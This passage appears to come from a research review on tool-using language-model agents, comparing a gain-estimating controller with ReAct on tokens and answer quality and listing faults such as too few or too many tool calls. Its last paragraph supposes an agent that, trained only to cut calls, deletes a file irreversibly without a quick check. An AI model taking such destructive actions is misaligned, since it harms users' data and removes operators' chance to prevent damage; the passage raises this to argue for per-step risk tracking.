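| Controller with a better check for repetition | 0.237 | 1,157 |

The abstract reports a saving of up to 10.6%, which is the difference between the last two rows. Both versions of the controller used more than twice as many tokens as ReAct and gave worse answers. The model's estimates of gain correlated only weakly (0.15) with the quality of its final answers. The controller's advantage is that an operator can see why it continued or stopped.

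*Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) lists three separate faults in tool-using models: too few calls, too many calls, and overthinking after a tool returns a result. The average number of calls can hide all three. For example, an agent that makes four calls on an easy question and none on a hard one has the same average as one that makes two on each.

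Call and token counts also don't distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, point out that deleting data may take very few tokens and do irreversible damage. They therefore record resource use, money and risk separately for each step. An agent trained only to make fewer calls might delete a file without running a quick check that would have shown it shouldn't.
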